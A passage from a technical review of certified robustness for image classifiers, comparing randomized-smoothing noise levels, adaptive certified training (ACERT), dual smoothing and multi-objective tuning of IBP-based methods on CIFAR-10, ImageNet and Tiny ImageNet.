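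| Radius | Share of copies required | $\sigma = 0.25$ | $\sigma = 0.50$ | $\sigma = 1.00$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$, CIFAR-10 | 84.1% | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| $2\sigma$, CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 42% | 22% | – |
| $3\sigma$, CIFAR-10 | 99.87% | 25% | 8% | – |
| $2\sigma$, ImageNet | 97.7% | 49% | 37% | 19% |

In practice, raising the noise level $\sigma$ stretches the curve to larger radii but also lowers it. When $\sigma$ rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the share of images certified at a radius of $2\sigma$ falls by almost half on CIFAR-10 but by only a quarter on ImageNet.

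One likely reason is that ImageNet photographs have a higher resolution. Averaging each block of two by two pixels halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so an image with twice the width and height can have twice the noise and still shrink to an equally clear small image. Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that any smoothed classifier for small images can be converted to one for images twice as wide and high, with the same predictions and twice the certified radius. The same $\ell_2$ radius is therefore harder to certify on small images.

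### Tables of the best noise level

A table that lists only the best noise level at each radius shows the envelope of several networks' curves. For CIFAR-10, it would list accuracies of 83%, 61%, 43%, 32%, 22%, 17% and 14%, and no single network in the experiment achieves all of them. The network with $\sigma = 0.5$ matches the envelope at radii from 0.5 to 1.0, but its clean accuracy is 17 points lower and its certified accuracy at radius 1.5 is six points lower.

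The main ImageNet table in Cohen and colleagues' paper has this format. Each row gives the chosen noise level and the clean accuracy, so readers can see that the rows come from different networks.

The row for radius 2 in that table appears to contain an error. It lists 19% certified accuracy and 57% clean accuracy at $\sigma = 0.5$, but the cut-off for $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.91, so that network can't certify anything at 2. The detailed results in the appendix give 0% for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 19% for $\sigma = 1$, so the row should presumably list $\sigma = 1$ and a clean accuracy of 44%.

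### Why too much noise shrinks the guarantees

Raising the noise level eventually lowers even the average certified radius. Mohapatra and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, using the same noise level for training and certification. The clean accuracy in the next table is calculated by dividing the average radius over all images by the average radius over correctly classified ones.

| $\sigma$ | ACR | Mean radius, correct images only | Clean accuracy | Worst class | Best class |
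|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 82% | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 75% | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 64% | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 47% | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 1.50 | 0.44 | 1.25 | 35% | 9.8% | 61.2% |
| 2.00 | 0.38 | 1.40 | 27% | 5.4% | 53.2% |
| 3.00 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 18% | 1.2% | 41.0% |

As $\sigma$ increases to 3, the certified radius of correctly classified images keeps growing, but fewer images are classified correctly. The average certified radius (ACR) rises until about $\sigma = 0.5$, because the larger radii outweigh the lost correct classifications, and falls from $\sigma = 1$.

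Mohapatra and colleagues explain the losses by the shape of the decision regions, the sets of inputs that the network assigns to each class. Suppose that one class occupies the interval from $-1$ to 1 on a line and another occupies everything outside it. The centre is at distance 1 from the boundary. With a little noise, all its noisy copies stay inside the interval, and the cut-off limits its certified radius to 0.38 at $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.76 at $\sigma = 0.2$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, about 95% of the copies stay inside and the radius is about 0.85. At $\sigma = 1$, only 68% do, and the radius falls to 0.48. Above $\sigma = 1.48$, most copies land outside, so the smoothed classifier assigns even the centre to the other class, and the first class's decision region disappears.

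The region disappears at much lower noise levels in higher dimensions, because the typical length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. For a ball of radius 1, Mohapatra and colleagues find that this happens at $\sigma = 0.651$ in three dimensions and at 0.141 in fifty. They also prove that unbounded regions can shrink, for example if they are shaped like a narrow cone.

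They calculate that if a class's region lies within the space that images occupy, smoothing can't certify anything in it above a noise level of about 0.71. Their networks still certify some images at $\sigma = 3$, so some of the regions must extend well beyond that space. Training on noisy images probably extends them, since many noisy copies have values that no real image could have. The calculation shows why noise can destroy a class's region, but it doesn't predict the noise level at which this happens in a trained network.

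Shrinking affects some classes much more than others, but an accuracy-radius curve for the whole test set does not show this. In one comparison, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of cats and 92% of cars at $\sigma = 0.12$, but on only 22% of cats and 68% of ships at $\sigma = 1$. Training on noise counteracts the shrinking but can overcorrect, making some classes expand at the expense of others. Using 10 or 25 noisy copies of each training image instead of one narrowed the gap between the best and worst classes only slightly. With 50 copies, the worst class at $\sigma = 0.5$ had zero accuracy.

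### Better base networks and several radii at once

The best noise level for a given radius also depends on the base network. Carlini and colleagues built one from two existing parts, a diffusion model that removes the noise from each copy and an ordinary image classifier. Because the classifier receives cleaned images, the same pair works at several noise levels without further training. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports the certified accuracy of this combined network on CIFAR-10, shown here next to that of Cohen and colleagues' 2019 networks.

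| $\sigma$ | Base network | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2019 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | with denoiser | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 2019 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 0.50 | with denoiser | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| 1.00 | 2019 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| 1.00 | with denoiser | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |

The denoiser helps a lot at the two lower noise levels, but at $\sigma = 1$ it certifies fewer images than the 2019 network at all three radii above zero. It used 10,000 noisy copies per image instead of 100,000, but this makes little difference at radii so far below the cut-off. The 2019 network may do better there because it was trained specifically for $\sigma = 1$.

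These uneven gains change the best noise level. For a radius of 0.5, the best noise level falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although the 2019 networks had nearly equal certified accuracy at those two noise levels. For a radius of 1.5, it falls from 1 to 0.5. A noise level tuned for one base network may therefore be too high for a better one.

A single system can also cover several radii if it chooses a noise level for each input, as *Dual Randomized Smoothing* proposes. On CIFAR-10, its fine-tuned version is less accurate at small radii than the best of the three fixed noise levels. At a radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy is 45.3%, compared with 57.0% for $\sigma = 0.25$. At 1.75 it is slightly ahead, with 8.8% compared with 7.3% for $\sigma = 1$. It certifies images at both radii, whereas the network with $\sigma = 0.25$ certifies none beyond 0.80.

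## Can each input have its own radius?

Each input can have its own training radius. On CIFAR-10 this greatly raises clean accuracy with almost no loss in average certified radius (ACR), but it lowers certified accuracy at 8/255. Randomized smoothing is harder to adapt, because its usual certificate holds only if the original and perturbed images get the same noise level.

Inputs lie at different distances from the nearest class boundary, so a single radius is too large for some and too small for others. In the two-feature example, the compromise classifier classifies every input correctly and certifies 90% of them at a radius of 0.15, because it leaves the difficult 10% with certified radii close to zero. A loss that uses the same radius for every input penalises this compromise, but a loss with separate radii doesn't have to.

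### How ACERT sets the radii

*Adaptive Certified Training*, by Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, introduces a method called ACERT that trains on each image at its current certified radius under IBP, up to a cap. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. A misclassified image gets radius zero, so its loss is the ordinary clean loss.
2. If IBP can certify an image at the cap, the image's radius is the cap.
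3. For every other image, a root-finding algorithm searches for the radius at which the worst-case lead of the true class reaches zero. This usually takes two to four iterations.
4. ACERT computes each image's certified loss at its own radius and updates the weights.

On CIFAR-10, the cap rises from zero to 8.8/255 over the first 80 of 200 epochs.

At a radius found in step 3, the true class and its closest rival are tied in the worst case. Training then tries to break the tie in favour of the true class, and this also enlarges the radius. To see why, let $m(\theta, \epsilon)$ be the worst-case lead for weights $\theta$ and let $R(\theta)$ be the radius at which it is zero. Since $m(\theta, R(\theta)) = 0$ stays true as the weights change, differentiating gives

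$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial m}{\partial \epsilon}\,\frac{dR}{d\theta} = 0, \qquad \frac{dR}{d\theta} = -\,\frac{\partial m/\partial\theta}{\partial m/\partial\epsilon}.$$

This follows from the implicit function theorem. The lead shrinks as the radius grows, so $\partial m/\partial\epsilon$ is negative and the two gradients with respect to $\theta$ point the same way. (Nurlanov and colleagues define the margin with the opposite sign, so in their notation training lowers it.) For the single neuron in the first section, the lead is $0.4 - 3\epsilon$ and the radius is 0.133. Adding 0.03 to the true class's score raises the radius by $0.03/3 = 0.01$, to 0.143.

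Because of the division by the slope, ACERT doesn't maximise the ACR exactly. The same 0.03 would add only 0.001 to the radius of an image whose lead falls ten times as fast, but the loss doesn't account for this difference.

For Lipschitz networks, no search is necessary. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, use the explicit lower bound

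$$R \ge \min_{i \ne y}\ \frac{z_y - z_i}{L_{yi}},$$

where $L_{yi}$ caps how fast the difference between logits $z_y$ and $z_i$ can change. They add a penalty on small values of a smooth version of this bound, for correctly classified images only. Enlarging the logit differences alone wouldn't be enough. Doubling every logit doubles the differences, but it also doubles $L_{yi}$, so the radius stays the same.

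### What ACERT gains

Nurlanov and colleagues compared ACERT with Fast-IBP, the improved form of IBP training with a short ramp-up. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results, all certified with IBP. ACR is given as a percentage of the 8.8/255 cap, and the clean weight is the clean loss's share of the training loss.

| Method | Clean weight | Clean | ACR | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-IBP | 0 | 48.94% | 41.23% | 34.97% |
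| Fast-IBP | 0.8 | 62.84% | 40.70% | 23.71% |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21% | 41.80% | 26.61% |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% | 41.20% | 24.41% |

Without a clean loss term, ACERT has 13 points more clean accuracy than Fast-IBP and a slightly higher ACR. But Fast-IBP reaches about the same clean accuracy as ACERT if the clean loss gets 80% of the weight. ACERT then leads by only about one point in ACR and three points in certified accuracy at 8/255.

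The difference is larger for networks with higher clean accuracy. At 75% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, ACERT's ACR is 18% of the cap, compared with 9% for Fast-IBP. At 38% clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, where the cap is 1/255, ACERT's ACR is 14% of the cap, compared with 7% for Fast-IBP.

This doubling probably overstates the benefit of separate radii. The Fast-IBP networks all had the same training radius and differed only in clean weight, but a smaller training radius can also keep clean accuracy high. One of the IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues tuned for 2/255 has 75.26% clean accuracy and certifies 54.29% of images at that radius. Counting only radii up to 2/255, the area under its curve is therefore at least $0.5429 \times 2/255$, or about 12% of ACERT's cap. Its full ACR might come close to ACERT's 18%, although complete verification gives it an advantage over networks certified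 with IBP alone.

ACERT does worse than Fast-IBP at the largest radii. Without a clean term, its certified accuracy at 8/255 is 8.4 points lower, but its ACR is higher, so it must certify more images at some smaller radii. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, ACERT certifies 12.42% of images and Fast-IBP certifies 17.29%. On MNIST at 0.3, the two methods are nearly equal, and ACERT's clean accuracy is 0.8 points higher.

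A simplified version of ACERT uses radius zero for misclassified images and the cap for all others, so it needs no root-finding. Its clean accuracy is 54.35%, compared with 48.94% for Fast-IBP and 61.82% for ACERT with two search iterations. Less than half of ACERT's gain over Fast-IBP therefore comes from no longer training for robustness on misclassified images, and the rest comes from adjusting the radii of correctly classified ones. With two iterations, each ACERT training step takes about three times as long as in Fast-IBP.

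### Does ACERT still need a ramp-up?

An untrained network has very small certified radii, so one might expect ACERT to start with small boxes and enlarge them without a schedule. Nurlanov and colleagues tested this by using the full radius of 8.8/255 from the start.

| Method | Clean weight | Clean, with ramp-up | Clean, without | ACR, with ramp-up | ACR, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-IBP | 0 | 48.94% | 33.44% | 41.23% | 29.64% |
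| Fast-IBP | 0.8 | 62.84% | 52.10% | 40.70% | 37.10% |
| ACERT | 0 | 62.21% | 52.65% | 41.80% | 38.95% |
| ACERT | 0.25 | 64.63% | 54.41% | 41.20% | 37.96% |

Without a ramp-up, ACERT loses about ten points of clean accuracy. Fast-IBP loses more than that with no clean term, and about the same with a clean weight of 0.8. Nurlanov and colleagues suggest that some images have large certified radii early in training and training at those radii restricts the network too much. This could happen if the network predicts the same class for almost every image, because it would then certify images of that class at large radii.

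### How strong the evidence for ACERT is

The comparison with SABR is less reliable than the one with Fast-IBP. Nurlanov and colleagues certified published SABR networks with IBP alone, although SABR relies on stronger verifiers, especially at small radii. Even so, SABR has the highest ACR in their main CIFAR-10 comparison, 42.45%, with 52.38% clean accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, ACERT's ACR is 1.4 points higher than SABR's, but a stronger verifier could reverse that order.

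The ACR is also a questionable measure of robustness. For randomized smoothing, Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a higher ACR made networks less robust on hard images. They reached the best ACR on CIFAR-10 with a method that discards hard images during training. ACERT keeps such images in its clean loss, and its clean accuracy rises, so it doesn't raise its ACR the same way. But a higher ACR doesn't show which images became more robust.

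The main results come from the best single runs. Seven repeated runs gave standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.32 points in ACR for two ACERT configurations, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the one-point lead over Fast-IBP. *Adaptive Certified Training* began as a 2023 workshop paper and appeared at the ECML PKDD conference in 2024, with public code. The 2026 comparison by Kaulen and colleagues covers IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP but not ACERT, so it doesn't independently check ACERT's results.

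### Why separate noise levels break the smoothing certificate

In randomized smoothing, the best noise level also differs between images. Low noise limits the radius of images far from a boundary, and high noise causes errors on images close to one. But Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) explain in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* that the certificates are not valid if the noise level is chosen to give each test image the largest certified radius. Alfarra and colleagues had proposed this method in 2020, and others followed.

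The earlier example of a class that occupies the interval from $-1$ to 1 on a line shows the problem. Suppose the noise level can be 0.5 or 2. Each cell gives the predicted class and its certified radius.

| Input | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 2$ | Larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inner class, 0.85 | outer class, 0.60 | $\sigma = 0.5$, inner class |
| 0.5 | inner class, 0.50 | outer class, 0.65 | $\sigma = 2$, outer class |

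The input 0 gets a certified radius of 0.85, but moving it by 0.5 changes the prediction. Each certificate is correct for a classifier with a fixed noise level, but the system switches between two such classifiers, and neither certificate covers the switch. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) also warns that the original and the perturbed input need the same noise distribution.

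A deployed system can't reuse the original image's noise level, because it may see only the perturbed image. One fix is to store a region around each image the system has certified and keep the noise level fixed inside it, but the predictions then depend on the order in which images arrive. Súkeník and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition camera that controls entry to a building. The camera would have to keep its stored regions for as long as it is in use, because restarting it would let attackers exploit predictions from the earlier session.

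### How slowly the noise level may vary

A certificate can allow for a varying noise level only if the level varies very slowly, because random noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 27.7, which varies by only about 0.35 between samples. At $\sigma = 0.45$, the length is about 24.9. The two clouds of noisy copies therefore hardly overlap, even around the same image. A base network could return one class on almost all of the first cloud and another on almost all of the second, and measuring the probability $p$ of the top class on the first cloud can't rule this out.

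Súkeník and colleagues turn this into a limit. If the certified image has noise level $\sigma_0$, a nearby image has a lower level $\sigma_1$, and each image has $N$ values, then no certificate based on $p$ alone can cover the nearby image when

$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0} < \sqrt{1 - 2\sqrt{\frac{-\ln(1-p)}{N}}}.$$

As $N$ grows, the right side approaches 1, so the two noise levels must be almost equal. The next table gives the minimum ratios from a slightly sharper version of the formula. The $p$ in the last row is close to the highest that 100,000 noisy copies can establish.

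| $p$ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.997 |
| 0.99 | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.995 |
| 0.999 | 0.908 | 0.953 | 0.994 |
| 0.99993 | 0.892 | 0.945 | 0.993 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.999$, ordinary smoothing certifies a radius of about 1.55. If the noise level varies by input, smoothing can't certify even a radius of 1 when any image within that distance has a noise level below about 0.477. In practice the two noise levels must be even closer, because the 0.477 limit ignores the distance between the images.

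Súkeník and colleagues built a valid method within these limits. It gives more noise to images that are far from their 20 nearest training images, and changes the noise level by at most about 1% or 2% per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it improved on constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by making the drop at the cut-off less steep, but was generally worse at 0.5. Neither clean accuracy nor the differences in accuracy between classes changed significantly. The calculation is too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

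### Keeping the noise level constant nearby

The noise level may differ greatly between distant images if it stays constant within each certified ball. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses this in two stages. A first smoothed network picks the noise level from a short list, and its own certificate gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which that choice can't change. A second network, smoothed at the chosen level, predicts the class and gives the usual certified radius $R_c$. The prediction is then stable within

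$$R = \min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

In the example with two noise levels, the chosen noise level switches about 0.37 from the input 0, so the valid radius at 0 is about 0.37, not 0.85. Images close to a switch get a smaller certified radius, but the noise level no longer has to vary slowly.

The total failure probability is at most the sum of the two stages' failure probabilities. Splitting the usual 0.001 equally between them reduces the radius only slightly, for example from 2.290 to 2.288.

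Sun and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with noise levels of 0.5 and 1. The table gives certified accuracy at five $\ell_2$ radii. Multiscale, an earlier method by Jeong and Shin, uses the largest noise level at which it can certify an image.

| ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $\sigma = 0.5$ | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed $\sigma = 1$ | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
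| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual smoothing's certified accuracy is up to seven percentage points higher than Multiscale's at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but eight points lower at radius 2. A network with a fixed noise level of 0.5 does slightly better than dual smoothing at every listed radius up to 1.5, even though only the dual system's classifier was fine-tuned. Dual smoothing's advantage is that a single system nearly matches the fixed-noise network at small radii and still certifies 17% of images at radius 2.

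On CIFAR-10, certification takes about 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Preparing the ImageNet training data for the first network took about 5,400 GPU-hours, because it required certifying the images at each candidate noise level.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) adapts to each input without changing the total amount of noise. It takes several noisy measurements of an image, and each can depend on the results of earlier ones. Two measurements with noise levels of about 0.71 give the same certificate as one at 0.5, no matter how the second uses the result of the first, so the adaptation is valid. But Sun and colleagues argue that a fixed noise budget limits how far the method can adapt to individual images.

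Sun and colleagues also suggest, but haven't tested, using a smoothed network to choose between deterministically certified networks, which could include IBP networks with different training radii. One difficulty is that the choice would have an $\ell_2$ certificate, whereas IBP networks usually have $\ell_\infty$ certificates. To cover the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the choice would need a certified $\ell_2$ radius of $2\sqrt{3072}/255$, or about 0.43. For 8/255 it would need about 1.74, a radius at which the smoothed classifiers above certify fewer than 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

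## Does reporting one configuration at one radius hide the frontier?

Reporting one network per method and radius hides most of the trade-off front between clean and certified accuracy, and it can make the better of two methods look worse. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned four certified training methods for both measures, they found networks that beat most published results on both. Many published networks fell short of the front because researchers had tuned them too little.

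### What the usual table leaves out

A typical results table gives one clean and one certified accuracy for each method and radius. For CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the *CTBENCH* table of Mao and colleagues lists MTL-IBP with 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy, and SABR with 77.86% and 63.61%. MTL-IBP scores higher on both, so it looks like the better method.

Among Kaulen and colleagues' retuned networks, a SABR network with 81.96% clean and 64.11% certified accuracy beats an MTL-IBP network with 81.54% and 62.82%. The two methods perform almost equally where certified accuracy is highest. These results favor SABR for a developer who cares about clean accuracy, although the earlier table suggests the opposite.

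Researchers also tune for different goals. Mao and colleagues maximised certified accuracy alone, De Palma and colleagues maximised the sum of clean and certified accuracy, and most other papers don't disclose their goal. The goal alone can change the published result, as three SABR networks from the retuned front show:

| Clean | Certified | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 83.10% | 60.03% | 143.13 |
| 81.96% | 64.11% | 146.07 |
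| 79.90% | 64.49% | 144.39 |

A researcher who maximises certified accuracy would publish the last network, and one who maximises the sum would publish the middle one. The two networks' clean accuracies differ by two points even though the method and the search are the same.

Many papers on robustness also report results at only one radius. Risse and colleagues checked 22 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 gave results at a single perturbation size. Five used a few sizes, and only five covered a wide range, three of which were about randomized smoothing. Accuracy-radius curves can cross, so a ranking at one radius may not hold at another.

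### What CTBENCH achieved with one goal

*CTBENCH* also has one row per method and radius, but it removed several other causes of unfair comparisons. Earlier papers often copied results for competing methods from publications that had used different verifiers and training schedules. Mao and colleagues trained every method in one code library, on the same seven-layer network, and checked the results with the same verifier. They used up to 250 evaluations to tune the settings by grid search, which tries combinations from a fixed list.

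Mao and colleagues also corrected errors in how earlier code handled BatchNorm. For example, when a batch of images was too large to process at once, some code split it and normalised each part with its own statistics instead of the full batch's. They also increased the penalty on large weights until training and validation accuracy roughly matched, because networks trained with published settings tended to overfit.

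These changes reduced the lead of newer methods over IBP. The table gives MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | As published | In CTBENCH |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The lead almost disappeared on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but most of it remained on the other two benchmarks. Fair tuning for a single goal was enough to show this, without trade-off fronts.

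Tuning only for certified accuracy can reduce clean accuracy. CROWN-IBP, which mixes IBP with a tighter linear relaxation, had published results of 71.52% clean and 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255. In *CTBENCH* it has 67.60% and 57.11%, about four points less clean accuracy and three points more certified accuracy. We can't tell from these two results alone whether the tuning improved the method or just found a different point on the same frontier.

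### Dominance and hypervolume

Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for the whole front. Suppose a search has found three networks:

| Network | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
| B | 70% | 65% |
| C | 72% | 58% |

Network A dominates C because it is better on both measures. A and B don't dominate each other, so they form the front.

The hypervolume measures how much a front covers, which is an area when there are two measures. Each network covers the rectangle between a reference point, here zero on both measures, and its pair of accuracies. Network A covers $0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48$. Network B has ten points less clean accuracy but adds a strip of $0.70 \times 0.05 = 0.035$, for a total of 0.515. Network C adds nothing because its rectangle lies inside A's. A new network with 75% clean and 63% certified accuracy would add a corner of $0.05 \times 0.03 = 0.0015$.

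### How the 2026 search worked

The search covered IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, using CNN7, the seven-layer convolutional network that most papers in this field use. Kaulen and colleagues ran it in CTRAIN, their open-source training library. (CTRAIN's page on PyPI, the index of Python packages, lists the study as a paper at the ICML conference in 2026.) For each method and benchmark, the search had five steps:

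1. Train networks with ten random configurations and measure their clean and certified accuracy.
2. Fit a statistical model to each measure. The model predicts the accuracy of untried configurations and how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Train a network with the configuration that should increase the hypervolume most, then update the models. Continue until there have been 100 trials.
4. Repeat the search with two more random seeds, for 300 trials in total, and combine the three fronts.
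5. Run a complete verifier on the networks on the combined front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

A configuration includes the learning rate, the optimiser, the warm-up and ramp-up lengths, the regularisation strength and the factor that scales the training radius. For IBP and CROWN-IBP it also includes the clean loss weight, and for SABR and MTL-IBP it includes $\tau$ or $\alpha$ and the attack settings. The search tuned these together because the best value of one setting often depends on the others.

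Kaulen and colleagues also set minimum accuracies to avoid wasting search trials on useless extremes such as plain adversarial training. At 2/255, for example, a network needed at least 60% clean and 40% certified accuracy.

To save time, the search measured certified accuracy with three incomplete verifiers and ran the slower ones only on images that the faster ones couldn't certify.

### Published results against retuned ones

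The next table compares the grid-search results in *CTBENCH* with the networks that Kaulen and colleagues selected from their fronts for comparison.

| Benchmark and method | Clean, grid search | Certified, grid search | Clean, joint search | Certified, joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255: IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
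| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255: IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
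| SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
| MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The new network dominates the old one in ten of the twelve rows, all except SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255. Clean accuracy improves by at least a point in all ten, but certified accuracy improves by more than half a point in only six.

The largest change is for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, which gains 11.5 points of clean accuracy and 6.5 points of certified accuracy. SABR certifies fewer images than CROWN-IBP in the grid-search results, but in the new results its certified accuracy is five points higher than CROWN-IBP's and its clean accuracy is 11 points higher. Showing a frontier around the old SABR configuration would not have corrected the ranking, because that configuration was far below what SABR could achieve, but better tuning for certified accuracy alone might have corrected it.

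CROWN-IBP also gains a lot at 2/255, 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy, but tuning may not explain all of it. *CTBENCH* uses a faster variant that bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class separately. Kaulen and colleagues turned this variant off on CIFAR-10 because it generally gave worse results.

The choice of code library doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations in CTRAIN, the results were close to the originals or worse. For example, IBP at 2/255 reached 67.35% clean and 53.21% certified accuracy, compared with the published 66.84% and 52.85%. The two studies used different complete verifiers, which could explain some of the smaller differences in certified accuracy but none of those in clean accuracy.

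### Which method leads where

Kaulen and colleagues merged the fronts of all four methods to find the best method for each trade-off. The table shows the highest clean accuracy and the highest certified accuracy on each method's own front, which come from different networks.

| Method | 2/255, clean | 2/255, certified | 8/255, clean | 8/255, certified | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, certified |
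|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 75.26% | 55.99% | 62.20% | 35.35% | 34.24% | 21.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 79.49% | 60.94% | 61.43% | 34.78% | 32.38% | 22.20% |
| SABR | 83.10% | 64.49% | 59.12% | 34.96% | 42.27% | 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 81.54% | 64.61% | 58.82% | 35.74% | 39.80% | 30.67% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP are on the merged front. SABR covers the part with higher clean accuracy. MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy, but its lead of 0.12 points is too small to be meaningful. The two methods divide the front the same way on Tiny ImageNet, where the differences are large enough to matter. SABR leads by about 2.5 points in clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP leads by 1.8 points in certified accuracy.

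At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are best at high clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP are better at high certified accuracy. The methods' highest certified accuracies are within one point of each other, which agrees with what Mao and colleagues suggested from single configurations, that all methods converge to about the same certified accuracy at this radius. But their table exaggerates the differences in clean accuracy. It shows IBP nearly six points behind MTL-IBP, although IBP can reach higher clean accuracy than MTL-IBP by giving up some certified accuracy.

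On MNIST at radius 0.3, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all contribute to the front and are hard to tell apart. One IBP network reaches 94.00% certified accuracy, while the MTL-IBP network chosen for comparison reaches 93.73%. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that IBP-based training has reached its limit on this benchmark, and they advise caution about claims of small improvements.

In a preliminary experiment with other network sizes at 2/255, a wider version of CNN7 was strong across the front but didn't account for every point on it. More than half of SABR's front consists of networks with the standard width. The verification limit in this experiment was 300 seconds, which may have favoured smaller networks.

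### How far the fronts can be trusted

Because the methods were tuned on the test set, the accuracies on these fronts are higher than we should expect on new images. To estimate the effect, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. The fronts were worse for all four methods at 2/255, and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. If the final networks didn't train on the images set aside, the smaller training set would explain part of this drop.

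Choosing the best of many noisy results also inflates the reported accuracy. Suppose ten configurations are equally good and the results of single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the ten runs will then score, on average, about 0.8 points above its true accuracy, or about 1.25 points with 100 such configurations. The inflation may differ between methods, since SABR and MTL-IBP each have 14 settings to tune and IBP has 12.

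Random variation also makes the front itself uncertain. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the chosen configurations at 2/255 with three seeds, some dominated others on average, so the configurations no longer formed a front. They ignore differences of up to half a point, but this threshold is low for the noisiest configurations. If two single runs each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so gaps slightly above half a point can easily arise by chance.

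Some fronts might also extend further with a wider or longer search. At 8/255, the SABR network with the highest certified accuracy has $\tau = 0.5$, the largest value allowed. Müller and colleagues used 0.7 at this radius, and the search could match that box size only by also raising the training radius. On Tiny ImageNet, the two listed SABR networks with the highest clean accuracy have $\tau = 0.001$, the smallest value allowed. SABR's hypervolume there grew by 9% between 50 and 100 trials per seed, so more trials might have improved it further.

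The reported times for search and verification add up to about 14,700 hours on high-end GPUs for the four methods on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. At 2/255, more than 80% of the time went into complete verification, while on Tiny ImageNet about three quarters went into the search. Running fewer trials would save time but make the fronts noticeably worse.

Finally, each front covers only one evaluation radius. The search varies the training radius, but nobody has measured how the chosen networks perform at other evaluation radii. For example, the SABR network with 81.96% clean accuracy was trained at a radius of about 3.1/255, and the MTL-IBP network with 79.87% at about 2.3/255. Both certify about 64% of images at 2/255. At 3/255, the SABR network might do better because its training radius was larger, or worse because its propagated box is tiny.

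Checking this would be feasible. Verifying the MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took about 21 hours per network with a limit of 100 seconds per image, so three more radii might take a few days per network. The time would change with the radius.

### Summarising a front by its hypervolume

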